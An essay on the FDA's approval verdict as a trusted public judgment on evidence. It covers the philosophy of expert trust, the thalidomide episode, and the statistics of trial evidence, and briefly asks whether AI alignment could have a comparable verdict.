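# Drug approval as a public verdict on evidence, and whether AI alignment could have one

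## Why people rely on approval verdicts they cannot check

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The FDA's decision is an approval verdict, a regulator's public yes or no on whether a product may be sold. The public relies on this verdict instead of examining the evidence. Dozens of national and regional agencies now issue such verdicts. Most people who take the approved drugs could not say what the trials found.

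A doctor offers a woman with high blood pressure a drug that reached pharmacies a few months ago. To judge it herself, she would need to know how many people took it in trials and for how long, what the comparison group received, whether those patients resembled her, how many dropped out and why, and whether the company chose its measure of success before seeing the results. She would need enough statistics to tell an effect from chance, and enough pharmacology to guess how the drug will interact with her other pills. She would also have to make sure that nobody had falsified the records. Instead, she has the phrase "FDA approved" and a doctor who may not have read the trial reports either.

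According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, approval means that the agency has reviewed data on the drug's effects and found that its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended population. Approval applies only to the drug's indication, which is the disease and group of patients for which the agency approved it. A drug that the FDA describes as safe can still cause harm, because the agency means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. A toxic drug might therefore be approved for a fatal cancer that has no other treatment but rejected for hay fever.

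### From molecule to pharmacy

The sponsor is the firm that runs the trials and applies for approval. It need not be the firm that discovered the molecule, as Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The agency does some research of its own, but it judges a drug on what the sponsor submits rather than testing the drug itself.

The FDA's *Drug Approval* case study depicts drug development as a funnel that starts with tens of thousands of potential drugs. Laboratory and animal tests reduce that number. To test a remaining drug in humans, its sponsor files an application with the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. The agency then has 30 days to let the trials start or impose a hold, which it rarely does. It is now trying to shorten this early stage. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that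 pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner.

The FDA's *Step 3* guide gives approximate numbers for the three phases of human testing before approval. Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how much of it the body can tolerate. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2, which enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. Phase 2 yields more safety data and helps researchers plan the larger trials, but it is too small to show whether the drug works. About a third of the drugs in Phase 2 move on to Phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and is meant to show a benefit in a specific population. Pivotal trials, on which the approval decision mainly rests, are usually Phase 3 trials. About 25 to 30% of the drugs in Phase 3 get through. At these rates,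 six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

The sponsor then submits a new drug application. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review, and aims to finish the review in ten months, or six for a drug that would be a significant improvement. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each write an evaluation, and their superiors weigh these. Some inspectors visit the factory. Others visit a sample of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the investigators' reports with patients' medical records. According to an older FDA count, the agency made 300 to 400 of these clinic visits a year and found numerous or serious deviations, a category that includes falsified data, in about 3% of them.

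Patients cannot tell from the words "FDA approved" which standard of evidence a drug met, and that standard has recently changed. For decades the agency interpreted a 1962 law as requiring at least two convincing trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default, as The Independent reported in *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). The single trial must be supported by confirmatory evidence, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, and the agency may still ask for more. Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study.

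If the agency does not approve the drug, it sends a complete response letter explaining why, and the sponsor can supply what is missing, ask for a hearing or withdraw. An approved drug goes on sale with an agency-reviewed label describing its benefits and risks. Because a few thousand trial patients are too few to reveal every rare harm, the agency collects reports of adverse events after the drug goes on sale (postmarket surveillance). It can then require new warnings or take the drug off the market. The agency approves some drugs for serious diseases early, based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as the level of HIV in the blood that takes the place of the outcome patients care about. The sponsor must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

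### Believing on someone else's evidence

The patient believes that the drug works, though she has seen none of this. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson in her position, who has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence, is not competent to carry it out, cannot assess the evidence that an expert has gathered, and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson's belief can still be rational, because she can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it.

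Hardwig admits that this is an odd kind of reason. When a patient learns that experts have examined a drug, she gains evidence about the experts, but the case for the drug is no stronger than before. A chain of deference therefore has to end with people who hold the evidence itself. For a drug, the chain runs from patient to doctor to agency to sponsor to the investigators in the clinics, which is why it matters that inspectors look at medical records. No one person at the end of the chain has to hold the whole case. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. In an FDA review, the statistician similarly relies on the chemist. Hardwig suggests that in such cases the knowledge may belong to the group.

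He argues that someone who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on her illness and make her own diagnosis. But he allows her to refuse to defer if she suspects that an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for a layperson than among experts, who can test each other's arguments and find the bias. A drug's sponsor has a stake in selling it, so the patient has good reason to discount the company's word and look for someone without that stake.

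Hardwig has little to offer on how she should find that person. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the problem in its hardest form, where a novice must choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
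- signs of interest or bias
- past track records

An approval verdict supplies some of these much better than others. It gives the patient almost no argument, and it is useful to her because it lets her do without one. Goldman doubts that argument would help her much, since most of what experts say to each other is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. At most, she could notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other does not.

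Agreement and expert appraisal are what the verdict mainly consists of. The sponsor claims that the drug works, and a second body of specialists, after looking for faults in the sponsor's studies, concurs. Goldman uses probability to show when a second opinion of this sort adds anything. Let H be the hypothesis that the drug works, S the sponsor's claim that it does, and A the agency's approval. The weight of the two together is a product:

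P(S and A | H) / P(S and A | not H) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)] × [P(A | S and H) / P(A | S and not H)]

If sponsors make the claim about as readily for bad drugs as for good ones, the first factor is close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on the second. If the agency approved 80% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones (invented figures), an approval would multiply the odds that the drug is good by eight. If it approved both at the same rate, the factor would be 1 and the approval would be no evidence that the drug is good, however eminent the reviewers. The same reasoning applies to the patient's doctor. A doctor who prescribes whatever the agency has approved is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", so a patient who treats the agency and the doctor as two opinions is counting one opinion twice.

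The agency's review can be useful even though it relies on the sponsor's own data. On Goldman's analysis, a second expert who starts from the first one's reasons still adds something if she considers objections the first missed and would have disagreed if they had held up. But bad data could mislead both the sponsor and the agency, and only the inspections guard against that.

On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The studies were economic analyses, so the gap does not measure bias in clinical trials, but it shows why a company's favourable report on its own product carries little weight alone. The FDA sells no drugs, but under a 1992 law it collects fees from the companies whose applications it reviews, and a patient cannot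 tell from the verdict how much that should worry her.

Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five, because a claim that only experts can judge today can become easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't verify an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse until it happens. He thinks treatments can work the same way, since onlookers can see a sick person recover, but this is too hopeful for many drugs. The woman with high blood pressure will never know whether her pill prevented a stroke, and a new drug has no record. She can go by the agency's record across many drugs, which she knows mostly through its famous successes and failures. In Harvard's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the agency, attributes its public standing to people's belief that it has kept them safe and that it generally "gets it right".

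Some philosophers think the novice's task is hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* later argued for giving it up, because a novice's attempts to settle conflicts between experts will not reliably leave her with a better justified judgment. An approval verdict removes part of the difficulty. An institution has heard the dispute and ruled on it, so the patient does not have to choose between rival experts on each drug. She has one institution to assess instead of thousands of claims. Goldman ends by asking what sort of intermediaries could turn blind trust into justified belief. A drug regulator could be one, provided that the patient has some way of assessing it.

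### Markets in which buyers cannot judge quality

Without such an institution, the damage would go beyond individual patients making bad choices. The economist George Akerlof showed why in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using the example of used cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only owners know which cars are good. At a price p, owners will sell only if their cars are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at three quarters of p, so she will not pay p for it. The same holds at any lower price, so nothing sells.

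The problem is in some ways worse for drugs than for used cars. The buyer of a bad car finds out within months, but a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and one who is harmed may blame the disease. Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling, whereas a drug company does not fully know whether its molecule works until it has run the trials. Mondaq reports estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, and a company that tested its drug thoroughly would have to recover that cost from customers who could not tell the drug from an untested rival. Left alone, the market would therefore fail to produce much of the knowledge about which drugs work.

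Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, addresses this problem directly. A regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, firms test more than they otherwise would. Akerlof's argument shows that buyers who cannot judge quality themselves need some signal of it that the makers of bad products cannot cheaply copy. It does not by itself show that the signal must come from a government agency with the power to refuse approval. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and professional licences as other remedies, and Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation is the best arrangement even for medicine.

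### Trust, trustworthiness and AI alignment

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude people take, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or body they take it towards. A careless agency could keep the public's trust for years if the harm it let through was hard to trace, and a careful one could lose it over a quarrel unrelated to its work. O'Neill concludes that more trust is a poor aim, and that people should want to trust only those who are competent, honest and reliable. Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the reliability of the trusted body. For a patient, warranted trust depends on signs that would look different if the agency were doing its job badly.

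People who use artificial intelligence (AI) are coming to be in a similar position. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims and respects the limits it is meant to, including when nobody is observing it. Alignment is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as costly to develop, open to misuse and capable of causing harm across a whole society. Users can read such a model's answers but cannot tell from them how it would behave with different instructions or more power. The company that built it has a product to sell. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed to a congressional hearing that the United States create an FDA-like regime for AI, and others have made similar proposals since. Carpenter and Ezell fairly complain that most of these rest on vague metaphors, since "an FDA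 for AI" could mean the trials, the power to refuse, the public's confidence or all three. It is more useful to ask which parts of the drug verdict make it worth trusting, and whether those parts could exist for alignment.

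## How refusing thalidomide made the FDA a trusted name

Carpenter told Harvard that the "most vivid event" in building the FDA's public reputation came when Frances Kelsey, one of its officers, refused to let the sedative thalidomide onto the American market. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale unless she objected within sixty days.

That law followed an earlier disaster. In 1937 an American firm sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a raspberry-flavoured liquid without properly testing it. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison. Drenth's *Guardian of Safety* puts the death toll at 107. The firm had not needed permission to sell the drug. The FDA, founded in 1906, mainly policed labels and impurities, and could act only against drugs already on sale.

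Congress had been arguing over a stronger law since 1933. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls the fight a campaign of attrition, in which some law was always likely to pass but its backers struggled to keep opponents from removing the important parts. According to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, public anger over the deaths got the bill passed and reshaped its drug provisions. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked.

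A drug could also go on sale without the FDA actively approving it. Kelsey explains in *Autobiographical Reflections*, a memoir that the FDA published, that if nobody objected within sixty days of an application's arrival, approval was automatic and the company could start selling. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey had heard that one drug once got through anyway. A reviewer with doubts could write to the company that its application was incomplete and list the deficiencies. When the company sent more material, a new sixty-day period began.

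### Fourteen months of asking for evidence

Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. As a graduate student she had worked on the sulfanilamide investigation. Later she had vetted papers for the American Medical Association, where she and her colleagues kept an informal list of doctors who repeatedly sent in poor work. At the agency she recognised many of those names in drug companies' applications. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all the new drug applications in the country.

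On 12 September the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that a German firm had launched in West Germany in 1957. People there bought it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Kelsey's biographer, Warsh (2018), writes that Merrell included glowing reports from Europe, so the agency treated the application as routine and gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer.

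Kelsey shared the review with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and any of the three could hold up approval. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, noted that animals tolerated large doses but absorbed the drug poorly, so it might have seemed safe because little of it got into the body. Kelsey objected that the reports on patients, about thirty in all, did not support Merrell's claims and that most were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

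According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Frances Kelsey wrote to Merrell on 10 November, the fifty-ninth day, that its application was incomplete. Merrell had not proved that thalidomide was safe, though WETA points out that Kelsey did not necessarily think at this stage that it was unsafe.

Merrell sent more studies, and Kelsey found those inadequate too. In late January or early February 1961, she came across a letter in a delayed copy of the *British Medical Journal* from 31 December. In it, a doctor named Leslie Florence reported peripheral neuritis in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. This nerve damage causes painful tingling in the arms and feet, and was possibly irreversible. Kelsey did not expect that from a sleeping pill, and she asked Merrell for more proof of safety. The company's contact man, Joseph Murray, had telephoned several times in this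 period without mentioning the letter. When she raised it, he said he had seen it at about the same time as she had. He went to Europe to investigate and reported that the effect was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey was unimpressed and had him question the American doctors who had tested the drug on patients for long periods, and several more cases turned up.

In May she told Murray in writing that evidence of the nerve damage had apparently been "known to you but not forthrightly disclosed". UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that Murray telephoned her boss, called the letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether the FDA might reconsider it, but her boss stood by her.

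The nerve damage also led her to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learnt that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could poison very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and that hormones taken to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some girls in the womb. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, it might well harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run another study and offered a warning label instead.

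Merrell had hoped to sell thalidomide by Christmas 1960, the season when sedatives sold best, and now Christmas 1961 was approaching. Murray kept up his calls, letters and visits. An FDA historian told UChicago Medicine that companies lobbied the agency in those days, but Merrell "took it up a notch". In September 1961 the company held a conference of its own investigators, who criticised the FDA as obstructive until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, which nobody had the data to answer. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a memo of 26 September in which Kelsey recorded telling Murray of her concern for the fetus while he pressed her for a release date.

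On 30 November Murray rang to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Women who had taken it in early pregnancy were having babies with severely shortened limbs and, in some cases, heart defects. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. Her objections had been largely theoretical, based on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. The FDA kept finding the application incomplete until Merrell withdrew it on 8 March 1962, so strictly speaking the agency never refused thalidomide.

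### The pills that went out anyway

Meanwhile, thousands of Americans had taken the drug, because a company could legally send an unapproved drug to doctors for testing. Merrell used this "investigational" distribution to advertise. By Drenth's figures, it sent 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The company told doctors that thalidomide would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much about keeping records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

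The FDA knew none of this and believed that only thirty or forty investigators had the drug, because those were the names Merrell had supplied. Merrell sent its first warning letter, in December 1961, only to them. In April 1962 the agency demanded the full list. Its inspectors then set out to visit more than a thousand doctors, collect the remaining pills and ask about pregnant patients. They linked ten American births to Merrell's tablets and at least seven more to thalidomide from overseas. Kelsey did not claim that this was a full count, and nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused. The Los Angeles Times (2015) gives a worldwide estimate of 10,000 affected babies in more than 40 countries.

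The distribution even confused the search for what was causing the deformities. The researcher Weicker, who was close to identifying thalidomide as the cause, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the deformities appearing in Germany. Only one had, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Weicker wrongly believed the drug was on general sale in the United States, so he concluded that thalidomide could not be to blame.

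### How a delay became front-page news

The first public warnings drew little attention. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had spent six weeks in Germany investigating the deformities. She described them to a meeting of physicians in April 1962 and to a congressional committee in May. According to Drenth, the *New York Times* covered the April talk as a one-off event, and the press ignored the May testimony.

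The story was useful to Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, whose antitrust subcommittee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, chiefly over high prices. He had proposed a law to curb prices and make companies prove that their drugs worked. In the early summer of 1962, his opponents gutted the bill at a meeting he knew nothing about. One of his aides then tipped off the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. In Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*, the journalist Morton Mintz recalls that he had never written about drugs or the FDA, but an editor gave him the assignment because he wanted an interviewer with "a capacity for outrage".

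Mintz's article appeared on 15 July under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Its opening paragraphs, which he reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, credit Kelsey's "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing the birth of hundreds or thousands of children without arms and legs. She had regarded the drug's safety as unproved and had refused to let Merrell hurry her. Mintz did not credit her with prophecy or a research breakthrough.

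Seventeen days later, the 2.5 million tablets became public knowledge at a Senate hearing. On 7 August President Kennedy gave Kelsey the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. Kefauver's group had nominated her after that year's winners were announced. Congress passed the new drug bill unanimously, and it became law on 10 October. By then Congress had dropped Kefauver's proposals on prices, which the industry disliked far more than the rest of the bill.

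### Reputation as a source of power

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) uses the history of the FDA to explain how a government agency came to control such a powerful industry. Statutes gave the agency formal authority, but Carpenter thinks its power came mainly from a reputation for competence and vigilance. A former FDA employee summarises the argument in Asterisk: the public admired the agency, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it, and scientists broadly accepted it.

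The agency could turn each of these attitudes into influence. Because it was admired, politicians found it hard to weaken and were more willing to give it new responsibilities. In the decades after 1962, courts deferred to its decisions, and companies made the departments that dealt with it central to their organisations. Carpenter describes three kinds of power that the agency held. Its directive power let it give orders, such as a recall. Its gatekeeping power let it keep a drug off the market, which also affected how companies developed drugs. Its conceptual power let it define the terms that everyone else used. No statute expressly gave the FDA the job of teaching the world what "efficacy" means or how to divide clinical trials into phases. Its definitions spread partly because researchers respected it and companies needed its approval.

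An agency's reputation also constrains it. In the 1980s patients with AIDS and cancer accused the FDA of keeping drugs from dying people. Carpenter argues that this attack on its moral reputation changed its behaviour far more than earlier complaints that it approved drugs later than European regulators did.

Carpenter has a theory of where trust in an agency comes from and what the agency can do with it. None of this shows that the FDA deserved its standing. O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and the thalidomide case gave the public some evidence about whether the FDA was trustworthy.

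### What a newspaper reader could learn from it

Suppose a reader in 1962 wanted to know whether the FDA examined drugs carefully. A careful agency and a careless one would both approve a good drug, so she would learn almost nothing from such an approval. But if a careful agency held back 90% of drugs with poor evidence and a careless one held back 15% (invented figures), then learning that the FDA had held one back would multiply her odds that it was careful by six.

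She can use this reasoning only if she knows that the evidence for the drug was poor. In September 1960 only a specialist could have seen what was wrong with Merrell's thirty reports. By the summer of 1962 she could read about the children in Germany and compare the countries that had sold thalidomide with the one that had not. Anyone could now check the experts' judgment, as with Goldman's eclipse. Approvals rarely become so easy to check. Kelsey had also held out against a company with a lot of money at stake, which was evidence against the suspicion that firms could push the agency around.

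The thalidomide case could not show that the FDA was careful rather than merely obstructive, because an agency that blocked every drug would have been even more certain to block thalidomide than a careful one. Merrell's investigators complained of roughly this kind of obstruction. To judge their complaint, newspaper readers would have needed to know how quickly the FDA approved useful drugs, which was seldom front-page news. Kelsey had received an application for an enema at about the same time as the one for thalidomide, and she supposes that she must have approved it, since it reached the market.

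### Doubts about the story

The FDA's own history presents the 1938 act as one of several public health laws that reached a president only after a disaster. Carpenter disputes the idea that tragedy produced these laws. In a passage quoted in Asterisk, he calls Kelsey's public triumph "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". The FDA had helped draft the legislation and confirmed the details of the story for Mintz. Carpenter finds a similar pattern in the 1930s. The agency had wanted authority over new drugs for some time before the sulfanilamide deaths, which at first received little coverage. Public sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture highlighted the death of a young white girl.

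Kelsey's objections and the birth defects in Europe were real, but the public heard about the FDA's success because Kefauver's office, which had a bill to pass, chose to leak the story. His staff had little reason to point a reporter to the agency's mistakes, which readers also need to know about to judge its reliability. Mintz heard about such mistakes after his article appeared, when FDA employees began telling him that superiors had rushed drugs through on inadequate evidence.

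The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) tightened control over the experimental use of drugs, which was how thalidomide had reached 20,000 Americans despite Kelsey. The law let the government demand records of what happened, signed promises from investigators not to pass a drug on to other doctors, and the results of animal tests before a company tried the drug on people. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests. Applications also no longer took effect by default, and the government had to approve them or offer the company a hearing, normally within 180 days. Critics can rightly point out that the law's main addition, proof of effectiveness, fitted the case badly. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, the 1938 act had been enough to keep it out of pharmacies,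 and Kefauver had proposed the effectiveness rule before most Americans had heard of the drug.

The most serious doubt is that this was a single correct refusal, and luck had a part in it. If Merrell had submitted better studies in September 1960, thalidomide could have gone on sale that November, before Florence's letter appeared and a year before the German withdrawal. Kelsey suspected that the application was so weak because Merrell took approval for granted. The outcome also depended on her temperament. In a memo about the pressure on her, she warned her superiors that another reviewer might find it expedient to give in.

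Other decisions from the same years look much worse. In 1960 the FDA approved Enovid, the first contraceptive pill, after the head of its Bureau of Medicine concluded that the evidence established its safety. According to Mintz in Nieman Reports, only 132 women had taken Enovid continuously for a year or more, and none for more than 38 menstrual cycles, although a woman might take it for as long as 29 years. A later FDA commissioner said on national television that this evidence was not enough. Mintz stresses that the issue was whether the evidence justified releasing Enovid, the question Kelsey had asked about thalidomide, rather than whether Enovid was safe. Merrell itself sold a cholesterol drug, triparanol, for 22 months before it came off the shelves, and Drenth reports that it gave some patients cataracts.

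A reader who knew about all three drugs would have had good reason to trust Kelsey, but less reason to trust whoever reviewed the next application. In 1962, Congress made approval depend less on the individual reviewer by specifying in law what kind of evidence a company had to supply.

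## How the 1962 evidence standard turns trials into a yes or no

The Kefauver-Harris drug amendments of 1962 told the FDA to refuse a new drug if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it worked. A federal court quoted Congress's definition of the term in *Pfizer Inc v. L Richardson* (1970). Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", conducted "by experts qualified by scientific training and experience". Such experts must be able to conclude from these investigations, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have the effect its label claims when used as directed.

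This wording rules out testimonials, which is what Kelsey thought most of Merrell's reports on thalidomide amounted to. It does not require certainty or agreement among all experts. The company has to prove only the claim on the label, so it can make its task easier by claiming less. The agency never has to prove that a drug is useless, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists lack of substantial evidence as a separate ground for refusal, alongside unsafe results and insufficient information about safety.

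### What makes a trial adequate and well-controlled

Congress left the details of trial design to the FDA. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the purpose of a trial as separating the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients seem better. The disease may ease by itself, patients may improve because they expect to (the placebo effect), and doctors may see the improvement they hope for.

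This is why trials have a control group. If 70 of 100 people with back pain feel better after a month on a new drug, nobody can tell how much the drug helped without knowing how many would have felt better anyway. The control group usually takes a placebo or an existing drug, though the FDA also recognises comparisons with a different dose, no treatment or past patients.

The groups being compared must also be alike. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might pick patients strong enough to tolerate it, who would have done better on any treatment. Random assignment prevents this and, on average, balances differences that nobody has thought to measure. It also lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a given gap between the groups. Many trials are blinded, so neither patients nor investigators know who is getting which treatment.

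The endpoint is the outcome the trial measures, such as survival time or the number of heart attacks. The FDA expects the company to name the endpoint and the method of analysis before the results come in. Suppose a company measured twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one would show a benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company could choose its endpoint afterwards, it could report only a favorable outcome.

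A well-designed trial can still go wrong when it is run. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. The drug's effects reveal to patients that they are not on the placebo, so they may try harder. The FDA may decide not to count such a trial at all.

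Trials are normally randomised, but they don't have to be. The agency can accept a comparison with patients outside the trial if doctors know the usual course of the disease well, the two groups of patients and their other treatments are very similar, the endpoint is objective, and the effect is too large for bias to explain fully. A company may also test its drug against an established one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. If neither drug worked in that trial, they would look equally good, so the result means little unless earlier trials found that the established drug had a large and consistent effect.

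### The drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review them in the Drug Efficacy Study. Panels of outside specialists examined about 4,000 products and some 16,000 claims made for them. The FDA then spent many more years turning the panels' ratings into decisions. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051, or nearly a third, ineffective. Another 167 were still pending.

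Citrus bioflavonoids, plant compounds that companies sold to stop bleeding from fragile capillaries, were among the failures. In a 1973 case, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that one panel had called this use "unjustifiable, and not proved", while another had found no proof that the products worked for any medical purpose. The FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of every drug containing them. One manufacturer sued to have its products declared exempt from the effectiveness rule, but it submitted no adequate and well-controlled investigation of them.

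A product could fail because nobody had shown that it worked, which is weaker evidence against it than a trial showing that it didn't. The maker of an old, cheap remedy had little reason to pay for a trial that might end its sales. Some of the successes are also less convincing, because panel members could draw on their own clinical judgment as well as on published trials. Still, doctors had prescribed the failed products for years without noticing a problem, which suggests that ordinary experience with a drug is a poor substitute for a control group.

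### What a second trial adds

A trial produces an uncertain estimate, but the agency needs a yes or no, so trials are usually judged against a threshold. Statisticians calculate how probable a result at least this favourable would be if the drug did nothing, and they call the trial positive if that probability is below 2.5%. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that an effective drug passes is called the trial's power. It depends on the size of the effect and the number of patients, and companies often aim for 90%.

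The agency also needs to know what share of candidate drugs work before it can tell how likely a drug that passes is to work. Suppose that 1,000 drugs each go into one trial, and 100 of them work. Then 90 of the working drugs pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. About 112 drugs pass in total, and 80% of them work, so if the agency approved drugs on this evidence, one in five of those approved would do nothing.

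If the drugs that passed the first trial go through a second, 81 of the 90 effective ones pass again. The expected number of useless drugs that pass again is 0.56, so more than 99% of the drugs with two positive trials work. This is the same calculation as for Goldman's second expert. Each positive trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9/0.025, or 36. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 1 after one trial, and reach 144 to 1 after two. The second trial adds expense and delay, and patients also lose the nine effective drugs that pass the first trial but fail the second.

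The result depends heavily on the starting odds:

| Share of candidates that work | Chance that a drug works after one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 42% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 99.3% |
| 3 in 10 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |

One in ten may be too low for drugs that have reached a pivotal trial, since a quarter or more of the drugs in Phase 3 pass it.

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that a useless drug that has passed one trial is no more likely than any other useless drug to pass the next. This holds for errors due to chance but often not for errors in design. Suppose that for 2% of useless drugs (an invented figure), both trials share a flaw that produces a positive result whatever the drug does. Eighteen of the 900 useless drugs would then pass both trials, and only about 81% of the drugs that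 passed both would work, down from 99%. A third trial with the same flaw would not remove those eighteen. This is why the FDA thinks two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

The agency also has to see the trials that failed. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would have about a 22% chance of at least one positive result and a 2.5% chance of two or more. If it could hide the failed trials, it would be as likely to get the drug past a two-trial rule as a company that ran only one trial would be to get it past a one-trial rule. The FDA counts all relevant trials, and a sound trial that found no effect can undermine the positive ones.

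### Harms that a trial can miss

A trial large enough to show that a drug works may be far too small to show that it is safe, because serious harms are often rare. If a proportion p of the people who take a drug suffer a particular harm, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no patient in the trial suffers the harm, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

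If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, if two million people took the drug, 2,000 would have liver failure. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would fail to appear among 3,000 patients about three times in four. Trials often rule out less than this because some of the patients are in the control group. If half of the 3,000 took a placebo, the true rate could be as high as one in 500.

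The rule assumes somebody would recognise the harm if it occurred. Liver failure in a healthy young person stands out, but an extra heart attack among elderly patients may not. The rule also applies only to people like those in the trial, and only for as long as the trial lasted. Merrell could have given thalidomide to thousands of men without learning anything about what it did to a fetus. The FDA tells companies that a trial good enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to support a conclusion about safety, and that they may then need a larger or longer trial.

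### Weighing benefits against harms

Even if the FDA knew all of a drug's effects, it would still have to judge whether they justified approval. For every 1,000 people who take it for a year, a drug might spare ten a stroke and give five a serious bleed. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, which no trial can measure. The FDA makes this comparison separately for each indication, and it may want a larger and more certain benefit from a drug with greater risks. It must also judge whether the benefit is worth having at all, because a very large trial can detect an effect too small to matter to patients, although even a small effect on survival may matter a great deal.

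How much proof to demand also depends partly on values. Let p be the probability that a drug works, and suppose that approving a useless drug does k times as much damage as refusing a good one. The expected damage is k(1 − p) from approving and p from refusing, so approval is better when p is greater than k/(k + 1). If k is 1, the threshold is 50%. If k is 4, it is 80%, which a drug reaches with one positive trial in the example above. If k is 99, it is 99%, which takes two positive trials.

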